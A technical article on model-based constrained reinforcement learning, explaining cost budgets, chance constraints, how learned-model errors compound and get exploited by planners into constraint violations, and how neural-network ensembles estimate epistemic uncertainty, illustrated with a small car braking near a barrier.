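# Model-based constrained reinforcement learning under model uncertainty

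## Constraints, learned models and two kinds of uncertainty

Model-based constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software to do a task well while keeping harm within a limit. In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, which counts undesirable events, and limits the total the agent may accumulate. In model-based methods, the agent also learns a model that predicts how its surroundings respond to its actions, and does much of its trial and error in that model. The predictions are always partly wrong, so a plan that stays within the cost limit in the model may exceed it in reality.

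A small car that must reach a goal behind some obstacles illustrates most of the difficulty. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran roughly this task on a real remote-controlled race car whose controller acts 60 times a second. Suppose the tyres' grip on the floor is unknown at first. The fast line past the obstacles is safe if the tyres grip well, but it ends in a collision if they grip badly.

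### Reward, cost and budget

Write s_t for the state at time step t (the car's position, heading and speed) and a_t for the action (steering and throttle). The next state follows from

s_{t+1} = f*(s_t, a_t) + w_t,

where f* is the true dynamics, a fixed function that the agent does not know, and w_t is random noise. Tyre grip is part of f*. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an episode is one attempt of T steps. For any policy and any dynamics f, real or imagined, the expected cumulative cost is

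J_c(π, f) = E[ c(s_0, a_0) + c(s_1, a_1) + … + c(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ],

an average over the noise and the starting position. J_r(π, f) is the same sum with reward in place of cost. A constrained Markov decision process then poses this problem:

maximise J_r(π, f*) over policies π, subject to J_c(π, f*) ≤ d.

The number d is the cost budget. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. For the car, reward could measure progress towards the goal, and cost could be 1 for every step in contact with an obstacle. (Vignola and colleagues charged their race car for the kinetic energy it lost in collisions.)

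Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each collision, instead of setting a budget, can fail to prevent unsafe behaviour. OpenAI gave an example when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for constrained reinforcement learning. If a self-driving car earns money per trip and pays a fixed fine per crash, reckless driving is the best policy when trips pay well enough. With a budget, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can work out the right fine from the safety requirement before running the algorithm. Too small a fine produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a fine may prevent the agent from learning anything.

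### What a budget permits

An expected-cost budget limits only the average, so a policy can satisfy it and still far exceed it in individual episodes. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, each step of contact with a barrier has a cost of 1, and the budget is d = 1. A policy that drives cleanly in 95 episodes out of 100, but skids into the barrier and stays there for 20 steps in the other five, has an expected cost of 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is within budget. A policy that clips the barrier for exactly one step in every episode has the same expected cost.

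A constraint on every state rules out both policies, because it requires that the car touch nothing at any step, with probability one. A high-probability constraint, also called a chance constraint, is slightly more lenient and requires only that the probability of an episode containing any forbidden state be at most some small δ. Both policies still violate this constraint at δ = 0.01, since that probability is 5% for the skidding policy and 100% for the clipping one.

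There is a bridge between the two kinds of requirement. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the inequality

P(any forbidden state in the episode) ≤ E[number of steps in forbidden states].

So if the designer cuts the budget from 1 to 0.01, the 1% chance constraint holds automatically, but the smaller budget also rules out some policies that satisfy that constraint. For example, a policy that crashes in one episode out of 200 and then stays against the barrier for 20 steps has an expected cost of 0.1, ten times the new budget, although its 0.5% chance of a crash is within the 1% limit. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally, that a suitable cost function can imply the probabilistic constraint but the two formulations are not equivalent.

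Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, consider budgets on expected cost insufficient in many scenarios. This seems clearly right for a robot that breaks on its first hard collision. Expected budgets remain among the most popular formulations, largely because they give cost the same mathematical form as reward, so the same algorithms can handle both. The meaning of a "safety" claim therefore depends on whether a violation is real cost above the budget or entry into a forbidden state.

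It also matters when the constraint applies. An algorithm can deliver a final policy that respects the budget after hundreds of crashes along the way. Raising the fine until collisions become rare enough is an example, because until then they were too frequent. Training-time safety is the stronger demand that J_c(π_n, f*) ≤ d for the policy π_n of every episode n. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe the asymmetry behind it: poor performance during learning is tolerable, and unsafe behaviour is not. (Even this is a demand on expectations. Every policy the car tries must be within budget on average, and a single unlucky drive can still exceed it.)

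Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's cost separately from the cost rate, which is the average cost over the whole of training. The cost rate is useful, but a few very high-cost episodes early in training can barely raise it if many harmless ones follow.

### The model-based loop

Instead of learning everything on the real floor, the car can learn a dynamics model and practise there. The loop runs as follows.

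1. The car drives under its current policy and records what happened, as triples of state, action and next state.
2. A regression method fits a mean prediction μ(s, a) of the next state to all the triples so far. Many methods also produce an uncertainty σ(s, a), an estimate of how far off μ may be.
3. An optimiser searches for behaviour that earns high reward and low cost in the model.
4. The car acts on the result, which yields new triples, and the loop returns to the second step.

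Frauenknecht and colleagues describe such a loop on the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over if left alone. The robot sent its data to a laptop, and a computing cluster retrained the model and ran many simulated copies of the robot in parallel to improve the policy, which was then loaded back onto the robot. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy substantially outperformed a conventional planning controller. The traditional argument for models is that they reduce the amount of real data needed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) matched two standard model-free algorithms, which learn without a dynamics model, on a simulated running robot, using 8 times fewer samples than one and 125 times fewer than the other.

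The third step can take several forms. In model predictive control, the method Chua and colleagues used, the agent plans a short sequence of actions at every time step, applies only the first, and plans again from the resulting state. The model can also serve as a simulator in which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy. Researchers call this approach "Dyna-style" after an early algorithm. *World Models* (2026), a survey, considers it relatively conservative when the simulated data only supplement the real data, because policy learning then does not depend entirely on long imagined trajectories.

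When the car's observations are camera images, predicting every pixel is wasteful. A latent world model compresses each image into an internal state and predicts how that state evolves, and the agent can plan or train a policy using those predictions. The loop hardly changes. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the same cycle of real data, model update and simulated practice in five agents that learn from images.

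### Fewer real mistakes, if the model is right

A crash simulated in a model causes no real damage. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives this as the main safety argument for models: an agent with a sufficiently accurate model can anticipate a violation, whereas model-free algorithms typically have to commit some violations before they learn to avoid them. The method of Wendl and colleagues also tries potentially unsafe behaviour in simulated rollouts, with a cautious policy available to take over on the real system.

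*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) counted constraint violations over the first 10,000 training steps of simulated navigation tasks and found that the model-free methods committed several orders of magnitude more than the model-based ones. This doesn't show that the model-based methods are safe from the very start, because the model's first 5,000 steps of data came from a random policy, which makes no attempt to avoid violations.

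Constraint violations during training can also be bounded without a model. Mestres and colleagues prove that if a model-free method starts from a safe policy, then with high probability every later policy exceeds the constraint by at most a small margin. This margin shrinks as each update uses more rollouts and less biased estimates. But the method needs many rollouts per update, and its robots were trained in a simulator before they ran in the real world, so an accurate simulator was still needed.

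An error in the learned model can make the car hit a barrier. The car approaches the barrier at 3 m/s and starts to brake 1 m away. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking deceleration. If the model has learned b = 6 m/s² from driving on a dry floor, it predicts a stop after 0.75 m. If the floor near the barrier is dusty and b is actually 3 m/s², the car needs 1.5 m and hits the barrier. The plan satisfies the constraint under the learned model, J_c(π, μ) ≤ d, but violates the constraint under the true dynamics, J_c(π, f*) ≤ d.

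*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that imperfect models can lead to real violations even when the model predicted that every action was safe. Vignola and colleagues observed this in simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks. Enforcing the constraint only on the mean model led to violations in both tasks, while their method, which also allowed for the model's uncertainty, kept within the budget throughout.

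### Noise and ignorance

The car's stopping distance is uncertain for two reasons. If the car brakes fifty times from the same speed on the same dry floor, the distances will vary a little because of grit, vibration and small delays in the brakes. Another fifty trials would give a better estimate of this variation but would not reduce it. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The car has never braked on the dusty patch, so even its typical stopping distance there is unknown. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and a few trials on the patch would remove most of it.

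Aleatoric uncertainty is the noise w_t, and J_c already averages over it. Epistemic uncertainty is about f* itself. The floor's grip, for example, has one true value, and J_c(π, f*) does not average over other possible values. An agent that confuses the two kinds of uncertainty may keep gathering data to reduce noise that data cannot reduce, or treat its own ignorance as harmless noise. Chua and colleagues separated the two in learned dynamics by training several neural networks, each of which predicts a spread as well as a mean. The predicted spread captures the noise, and disagreement between the networks signals a lack of data.

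Learning can be simple when the only unknown is one number. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) considers a car keeping its lane on a wet or icy road with an unknown friction coefficient. Its method updates the mean and variance of the coefficient with every measurement. Learning a dynamics model is harder because it requires estimating a whole function accurately, at every speed and on every surface.

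What counts as irreducible uncertainty depends on what the model can represent, so the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear-cut than textbooks suggest. A coin toss counts as aleatoric, but as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. Similarly, a model that ignores tyre temperature will treat its effects as noise, though a richer model could learn them.

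A more serious complication is that more data removes epistemic uncertainty only when it comes from the relevant region. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with two regions in which all training data come from the first and the question is about the second. Data from the first region carry no information about the second at any sample size, but a single noise-free observation from the second answers the question. For the car, a thousand laps on dry floor may reveal nothing about ice, while one braking manoeuvre on ice reveals a great deal. Young also shows that if a fraction η of the data comes from the second region, the agent needs on the order of 1/η samples before its uncertainty there falls appreciably. This is a problem for a safe learner because it has often been avoiding the region where it needs data.

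### Why safety needs prior knowledge

Before its first drive, the controller has no data, and for any policy there are conceivable dynamics under which the car hits something, for example if the steering works backwards. Even zero throttle can't be assumed safe without prior knowledge that it keeps the car still. Vignola and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge generally "ill-posed" because nobody can certify any policy as safe without some structural assumption about f*.

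In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) discuss the simplest version of the obstacle, the "Heaven or Hell problem". An agent has two actions, one with unbounded positive reward and one with unbounded negative reward, and it can only guess which is which. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) meet the same obstacle in learning theory, where a learner that must never violate an unknown constraint needs an initial set of actions that is safe under every constraint it considers possible.

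Much of the difficulty comes from requiring that unsafe events never happen. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) shows that an agent allowed to cause some unsafe events can identify the unsafe actions after a finite expected number of trials. Those events may be acceptable for a toy car with a rubber bumper, but not for a surgical robot.

The prior knowledge usually comes in one or more of these forms:

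- A safe starting policy, such as driving at walking pace with a wide berth. Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one policy satisfies J_c(π, f) ≤ d − Δ for every dynamics f that the prior knowledge allows, with some slack Δ > 0 left over.
- An initial dataset, from which the agent can fit a first model and learn to stay near the behaviour that the data cover.
- A simulator with bounded error. If the simulator predicts μ_0(s, a) and the designer knows a bound u(s, a) on the gap to reality, then f* lies somewhere in the set of all f with |f − μ_0| ≤ u, and a policy that is safe for the whole set is safe on the floor.
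- Smoothness assumptions, which limit how fast outcomes can change. If the car stops within 0.1 m from 1 m/s, and each extra metre per second can add at most 0.6 m, then from 1.5 m/s on the same floor it stops within 0.4 m. Nobody has to try it first.

Smoothness is rarely enough alone, because it extends knowledge from a safe point that the agent must already have. Even having both may not be enough. Liaw and Plaut give their agent a harmless option of doing nothing, a task policy that works in familiar situations, and a smoothness bound. They prove that if every situation the agent meets is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall against the best choices shrinks to zero, because the agent learns nothing by doing nothing and risks catastrophe by doing anything else.

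For their hardware experiment, Vignola and colleagues supplied the prior knowledge as a dataset of real trajectories recorded before online learning began. The guarantee covers only the episodes that the algorithm controls, so it does not cover any collisions during those earlier drives.

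## How model error becomes a constraint violation

In the braking example, the car hit the barrier because its model had one number wrong, the deceleration on a dusty floor. A learned model usually has many smaller errors spread over its predictions. Some add enough real cost to exceed the budget, while others never matter. A formula with a short derivation shows which errors matter.

### From one-step errors to extra cost

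We can compare a policy π's predicted cost J_c(π, μ) with its real cost J_c(π, f*) using a sequence of mixed episodes numbered from 0 to T. In episode k, the model produces the first k transitions and the real environment produces the rest. Episode 0 is entirely real and episode T is entirely simulated, so the gap between real and predicted cost is the sum of the differences in cost between consecutive episodes. Episodes t and t+1 differ only in whether the real environment or the model produces the transition out of s_t. In both episodes, the model produces all earlier transitions and the real environment produces all later ones.

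Write V_{t+1}(s) for the expected real cost from state s at time t+1 until the end of the episode. Then

J_c(π, f*) − J_c(π, μ) = Σ_t E[ V_{t+1}(s_real) − V_{t+1}(s_model) ],

where s_real and s_model are the next states that reality and the model produce from the same state and action. The average runs over the states and actions that π visits in the model.

To turn this into a bound, let β be the most by which V can differ between two states. Let D(s, a) be the largest difference between the probabilities that reality and the model give to any set of next states. Each term is then at most β times D, so

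J_c(π, f*) − J_c(π, μ) ≤ β · Σ_t E[ D(s_t, a_t) ].

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls its version of this result the cost simulation lemma, which discounts later costs and allows other measures of distance. The choice of distance matters when the dynamics are nearly noise-free, because D as defined here treats two predictions a millimetre apart as completely different. A distance that grows with the gap between the predicted states avoids this, and β then limits how fast V changes between nearby states.

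The factor D is the model's error over a single step. Because the average is over states the policy visits in the model, only errors at those states count. Errors in predicting how a car reverses, for example, don't matter if the policy never reverses in the model. The factor β measures how much an error in the next state can change future cost. Suppose the model leaves out a 5% chance of a skid at one step. If the skid would leave the car against the barrier for 20 steps, the real cost is 0.05 × 20 = 1 higher than predicted, which is the whole budget in the earlier example. If the car would touch the barrier for only one step, the same error adds 0.05.

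The lemma also explains why a model's good score on past data is weak evidence of safety. The data come from earlier policies, and the new policy may visit other states. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on one policy's data and measured its error as they continued to optimise the policy. The error rose as the new policy moved away from the old one, but more slowly when the model was trained on more data.

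The penalty paper tested planning on the learned model alone, with no allowance for model error, in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square. This method converged towards the best possible policy, but along the way it produced more policies that exceeded the budget than any variant with an allowance for model error.

### How errors grow along a rollout

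The lemma compares costs, but the distance between a predicted trajectory and the real one can also grow, because each prediction becomes the input to the next.

Suppose that a single prediction is never off by more than ε. Suppose also that the true dynamics are Lipschitz with constant L, which means that two states a distance x apart are at most Lx apart one step later under the same action. Let e_k be the distance between the predicted and the real state after k steps with the same actions, leaving noise aside. The next prediction adds a new error of at most ε, and the dynamics stretch the existing error by at most L:

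e_{k+1} ≤ ε + L·e_k.

Starting from e_0 = 0, this gives e_1 ≤ ε, then e_2 ≤ ε + Lε, and after H steps

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^{H−1}) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply εH if L = 1. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the same bound for latent world models. With ε = 1 cm, the worst cases are:

| Steps H | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 cm | 8 cm | 11 cm |
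| 20 | 9 cm | 20 cm | 57 cm |
| 40 | 10 cm | 40 cm | 443 cm |

So at L = 1.1, a 20-step plan that leaves half a metre between the car and the barrier can end in a collision even if each prediction is off by at most a centimetre. The accumulated error behind this example is an upper limit, and in practice errors in different directions partly cancel.

Experiments support the dependence on L. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained neural networks on simple linear systems whose stability they could set. In stable systems the error soon levelled off. It grew quickly as the systems approached instability, and beyond that point it diverged too fast to compute. More noise made predictions worse from the start but did not make them diverge faster. In most cases where the error levelled off, it did so only after the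 predictions had become useless for control. Many systems that need a safety constraint, such as a robot that falls over when left alone, are unstable.

Janner and colleagues replayed 450 steps of a simulated one-legged hopping robot in a learned model 1,000 times, and the regular hopping motion gradually broke down. Errors also grow over longer predictions in more recent models. In *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), a study of a four-legged robot, the prediction error fell after the first training iterations but still grew with the prediction horizon. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), which trains a driving policy in a latent world model, replayed real action sequences in the model and found that errors in predicted reward increased with rollout depth.

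Lower one-step error doesn't reliably solve the problem. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of a latent world model whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. One-step accuracy predicted planning success fairly well for nearby goals, but for distant goals the two most accurate versions did worse than a controller that acted at random. The paper limits this finding to its task, planner and class of model, but it is still a good reason not to choose a model by its one-step score.

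Another option is to train a separate predictor for each future time step, so that no prediction feeds into another. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) describes this as a way to partly avoid compounding errors. It also notes that controllers may exploit a model's compounding errors.

### How the search for a good plan selects errors

Suppose an optimiser compares 1,000 candidate plans. Each has a true cost of 12, and the budget is 10. The model's estimate of each cost has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A plan looks feasible if its error is −2 or lower, which has a probability of 2.3%. About 23 plans therefore look feasible, although all of them exceed the budget.

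The model's estimates here are right on average, so the bias comes from the search. With one candidate, the chance that an unsafe plan passes is 2.3%. The chance that at least one passes rises to 21% with 10 candidates and 90% with 100. This is model exploitation, and it requires only a large number of candidates and a rule that keeps the ones that look best.

Adding safe plans may not help. Suppose we add another 1,000 plans, each with a true cost of 8, and about 977 of them look feasible. Nearly 98% of the feasible-looking plans are now safe. But a fast route close to the obstacles usually earns more reward than one that stays well clear of them. If every unsafe plan earns more than every safe one, the optimiser will still choose one of the 23 unsafe plans that look feasible.

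Selecting plans with an imperfect model does more harm when there is a constraint. In an unconstrained problem, an overrated plan only yields less reward than expected. A constrained optimiser is often drawn towards the constraint boundary, because going faster or cutting closer increases reward but uses up the budget. At the boundary, even a small underestimate of cost produces a violation. Plans slightly over the limit are also the hardest to reject. In this example, a plan with a true cost of 10.5 passes the check 31% of the time.

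In practice, estimation errors are correlated because similar plans pass through similar states. This leaves fewer independent chances for an error to make an unsafe plan look feasible, but one shared underestimate can make many similar unsafe plans look feasible at once.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect of selection directly by carrying out a planner's current best plan after every round of its search. In one task, the planner used DINO-WM, a released latent world model, to move through a door between two rooms. It searched with the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcome and samples the next 300 around those. It minimised distance to the goal, not a safety cost. The predicted distance kept falling throughout the search, but the success rate in the simulator peaked at 56% after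 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

Keeping actions within the range of the training data reduced that failure rate only to 37%. On a robot-arm task with a cube, it made no difference, because the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Examining the predicted trajectory didn't help much either, because the failing plans ended in predicted states that looked realistic.

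Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. In the two-room task, part of the loss came from position labels in the released data that disagreed with the images, which an optimiser can exploit as readily as any other error.

Selection and compounding also reinforce each other. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how optimised action sequences push a model into states that its training data rarely or never covered. The model's errors are large there and accumulate over the rest of the rollout.

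*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another under the model but a lower return in reality. It proves that, among policies that may change their behaviour over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all equal. The theorem is about reward, but it carries over to cost, which is also a sum along a trajectory. Reversing the order of two policies that are both well within the cost limit causes no violation. The reversals that matter for constraints are those in which an unsafe policy has a lower predicted cost than a safe one.

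There is also evidence that exploitation can be mild. When Janner and colleagues trained the hopping robot on short rollouts, its predicted and real returns were highly correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. This is encouraging for reward, but they did not impose a constraint, and a model that underestimates return can still fail to predict a rare cost.

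### Hazards that the data never showed

A model can be accurate on all its training data and still miss a hazard. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* using a Dubins car, a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. Seo and colleagues trained a latent world model on camera images and steering commands, but the data did not show the car entering the rectangle.

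They then gave the model a sequence of steering commands that leads into the rectangle. The predicted images were reasonable until the car reached the rectangle, when it jumped out and reappeared in a safe place. A planner that relied on this prediction would treat driving into the rectangle as harmless.

Such a jump is physically impossible, but each predicted image looks normal by itself. Seo and colleagues explain that the model tends to map unfamiliar situations onto familiar internal states. A check of the predicted states alone can therefore miss the problem, which shows up in the combination of state and action.

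In terms of the lemma, the one-step error at the edge of the rectangle is about as large as it can be, and the future cost it affects is that of a complete failure. Testing the model on held-out data from the same source would not reveal this error, because those data also contain no points inside the rectangle.

### When the cost function is learned too

So far the cost function c has been known, and only the dynamics were uncertain. Often the agent must learn both. It may receive a signal when it touches something fragile, for instance, without having a formula for which camera images count as contact. If ĉ is the learned cost, the gap between real and predicted cost gains a second part:

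Σ_t E[ c(s_t, a_t) − ĉ(s_t, a_t) ],

again averaged over what the policy does in the model. Even perfect dynamics would leave this part untouched. The car could predict its position to the millimetre and still fail to recognise that the position is inside a wall.

Rare costs are especially easy to miss. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded states are unsafe. A classifier that labels every state safe is 99% accurate, but it predicts zero cost for every plan. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* addresses this bias towards safe data in two ways. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, which it describes as more robust to unbalanced data than a single neural network. It also stores safe and unsafe examples separately and caps the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in training. These steps make better use of the available unsafe examples, but they can't add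 examples of kinds of accident that never occurred.

Seo and colleagues varied the number of unsafe examples in the data by combining 1,000 expert trajectories, which stayed clear of danger, with up to 1,000 random ones, some of which crashed. With all 1,000 random trajectories, failures made up 11% of the data and the failure classifier was 97% accurate. With between 10 and 100, failures made up less than 2% and accuracy was about 90%. With none, accuracy was 82%. The system's judgement of which states were safe suffered far more. When the system made no allowance for uncertainty, its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe states equal weight, fell from 97% with all the random trajectories to 50% with none, which is no better than guessing.

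Some models leave out the harmful event. In *Learning to Walk With Less*, the model of a four-legged robot predicted observations and rewards but not the collisions that end an episode, so a simulated walk could continue through a collision. A budget on collisions would have had no effect in that model.

A model can also overestimate cost. The world model in *Dreamer-SAC* predicted collisions and off-road driving more often than they occurred. Overestimation makes a policy overly cautious and reduces its reward, but it does not cause violations by itself. Underestimation is therefore worse for safety, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two.

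### What short rollouts fix and what they hide

The usual remedy for compounding error is to keep rollouts short. Janner and colleagues start many short rollouts from real recorded states instead of a few long ones from the beginning of the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that once the model is good enough, practical versions often train the policy on 5 to 20 times as much simulated data as real data.

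The theory supports the method less clearly than the results do. Janner and colleagues' bound on the gap between predicted and real return has one term that grows with rollout length and one that shrinks. With worst-case estimates of model error, the bound is smallest at a length of zero, which means not using the model at all. It is smallest at a short, nonzero length only if the model's error under the current policy is low enough. For the hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced a worse policy, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

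Those results concern reward. A constraint raises a different problem, because harm may come long after the action that caused it. Suppose the car again approaches the barrier on the dusty floor at 3 m/s, where it needs 1.5 m to stop. Its planner looks ahead 8 steps of 0.05 seconds each, and in those 0.4 seconds the car covers 1.2 m at full speed. At 1.6 m from the barrier, the planner predicts no collision and keeps the car at full speed. Two steps later, the planner still predicts no collision, but the car is 1.3 m from the barrier and can no longer stop in time.

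The model in this example is perfect, and the short horizon alone causes the crash. To check that braking will work, the planner must simulate the car until it stops, which takes one second, or 20 steps. In the table above, with L = 1.1, going from 8 steps to 20 raises the worst-case error from 11 cm to 57 cm. So a longer horizon lets the planner detect the delayed harm, but makes its predictions less accurate.

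*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* plans 8 steps ahead and discounts predicted cost so steeply that a collision in the eighth step counts less than 0.2% as much as one in the first. It lists a measure of risk over longer horizons as future work. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues more generally that a useful short rollout does not show that a long-term safety condition holds, because what happens beyond the rollout still affects the decision.

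A method can instead use a learned value function to estimate the cost that remains after a rollout ends, but this estimate may be poor in the states where it is needed. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) discusses the "edge-of-reach" problem, in which short rollouts end in states whose values the algorithm never trained directly. The algorithm then substantially overestimates future reward. The corresponding risk for cost is underestimation, where a dangerous final state receives a low cost estimate.

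The paper's solution is to use longer rollouts and cut them off when estimated uncertainty becomes too high. Discounting gives the final value estimate less weight as the rollout gets longer. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps and 13% after 200. Under an undiscounted budget such as J_c ≤ d, the weight does not shrink, so a crash at step 200 counts as much as one at step 5.

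Frauenknecht and colleagues also warn that short horizons can make decisions short-sighted. They let a rollout continue while the model's estimated uncertainty stays low, both at each step and in total. The safe rollout length therefore depends on how accurate these uncertainty estimates are.

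## Estimating what a neural network model does not know

A neural network returns a prediction for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. If the car has never braked in a dusty corner, its model still predicts a stopping distance there, with no sign that the prediction is a guess. The usual remedy is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ.

### Training the ensemble

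Chua and colleagues introduced this remedy to planning with deep networks in 2018. Their model is a probabilistic ensemble, which they train as follows.

1. From the N recorded transitions, draw N at random with replacement, separately for each network. On average, each network's dataset leaves out about 37% of the transitions and repeats others.
2. Give each network its own random starting weights.
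3. Train network i to output a mean μ_i(s, a) and a covariance Σ_i(s, a) for the next state.

For a one-dimensional state with variance σ_i², training minimises the sum over transitions of

(s′ − μ_i)² / σ_i² + log σ_i².

The first term penalises errors, but less heavily where the network predicts a large spread. The logarithm stops the network from predicting a large spread everywhere. The loss is lowest when σ_i² equals the typical squared error at similar inputs, so with enough data σ_i² approaches the variance of the noise.

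All the networks fit the same pattern where data are plentiful, so their means agree. Where no data constrain them, their different datasets and starting weights lead to different predictions. The predicted spread cannot replace this disagreement because, as Chua and colleagues point out, it takes arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs.

In a comparison of model types, probabilistic ensembles of five networks did best on every task except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart. A single network that did not predict the spread of outcomes did worst.

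### Splitting the variance

To see how an ensemble separates noise from ignorance, treat a whole braking manoeuvre from 3 m/s as one transition, so that the only thing to predict is the stopping distance. The car's position is an input, so the networks can learn a different grip for each part of the floor. For the dusty corner, three networks predict:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
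| Mean | 0.9 m | 1.2 m | 1.5 m |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |

With K networks, and μ̄ for the average of their means, the total variance is

(1/K) Σ_i σ_i² + (1/K) Σ_i (μ_i − μ̄)².

The first part is the average predicted noise variance, (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04)/3 = 0.02 m², which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second part is the variance of the means, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. With μ̄ = 1.2 m, it is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06 m². The total variance is 0.08 m², which gives a standard deviation of 0.28 m. Three quarters of the variance comes from lack of data.

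In the earlier example, the car needed 1.5 m to stop on dust, 0.3 m more than the average prediction. This difference is about one total standard deviation. If we counted only the noise, it would be more than two standard deviations and would look like a rare event.

The networks in an ensemble can also all make the same wrong prediction. If position were not an input, all three networks would predict the dry-floor distance of 0.75 m in the dusty corner, with almost no disagreement. Frauenknecht and colleagues, in their 2026 overview, therefore treat disagreement as a sign of model error only under the assumption that the networks have enough capacity to represent the real dynamics.

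### What each score measures

An algorithm usually needs a single number to measure the model's ignorance at each state and action. We can compare possible measures by considering two more places, where the car has braked many times. On the dry floor, the networks predict means of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. On a gravel strip, where stopping distances vary a lot, they predict means of 1.19, 1.20 and 1.21 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.20 m. A good measure of ignorance should be low in both places and high in the dusty corner.

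| Score | Dry floor | Gravel | Dusty corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the means | 0.01 m | 0.01 m | 0.24 m |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.05 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total standard deviation | 0.05 m | 0.20 m | 0.28 m |
| Average pairwise divergence | 0.010 | 0.001 | 2.1 |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.78 |

The largest predicted standard deviation is the same on gravel and in the dusty corner, so it does not distinguish noise from ignorance. It can still work in practice. *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning from a fixed dataset, found it about as useful as ensemble disagreement on standard benchmarks and more useful on tasks that took the agent outside its data. This is probably because standard simulators have no noise, so any spread a network predicts there reflects its own errors.

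The total standard deviation mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* notes that researchers have interpreted penalties of this kind as aleatoric, epistemic or both.

The standard deviation of the means separates the three places well, but it doesn't account for the size of the noise. A 10 cm gap between means is a clear disagreement if outcomes vary by 1 cm, but if they vary by 50 cm, the gap may only reflect random differences between the networks' training samples.

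A pairwise divergence takes this into account by comparing whole predicted distributions. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) averages a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence over all pairs of networks. If two networks predict the same noise σ and means a distance x apart, the formula reduces to x²/(8σ²). The drawback is that harmless disagreements can score high when there is hardly any noise. With σ = 0.1 mm, a disagreement of 1 mm scores 12.5, six times as much as the dusty corner.

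The Jensen–Rényi divergence compares all the networks at once. Write p_i for the distribution that network i predicts, and measure the spread of a distribution p by its Rényi entropy of order 2, R(p) = −log ∫ p(x)² dx. The score is

R( (p_1 + … + p_K)/K ) − ( R(p_1) + … + R(p_K) )/K,

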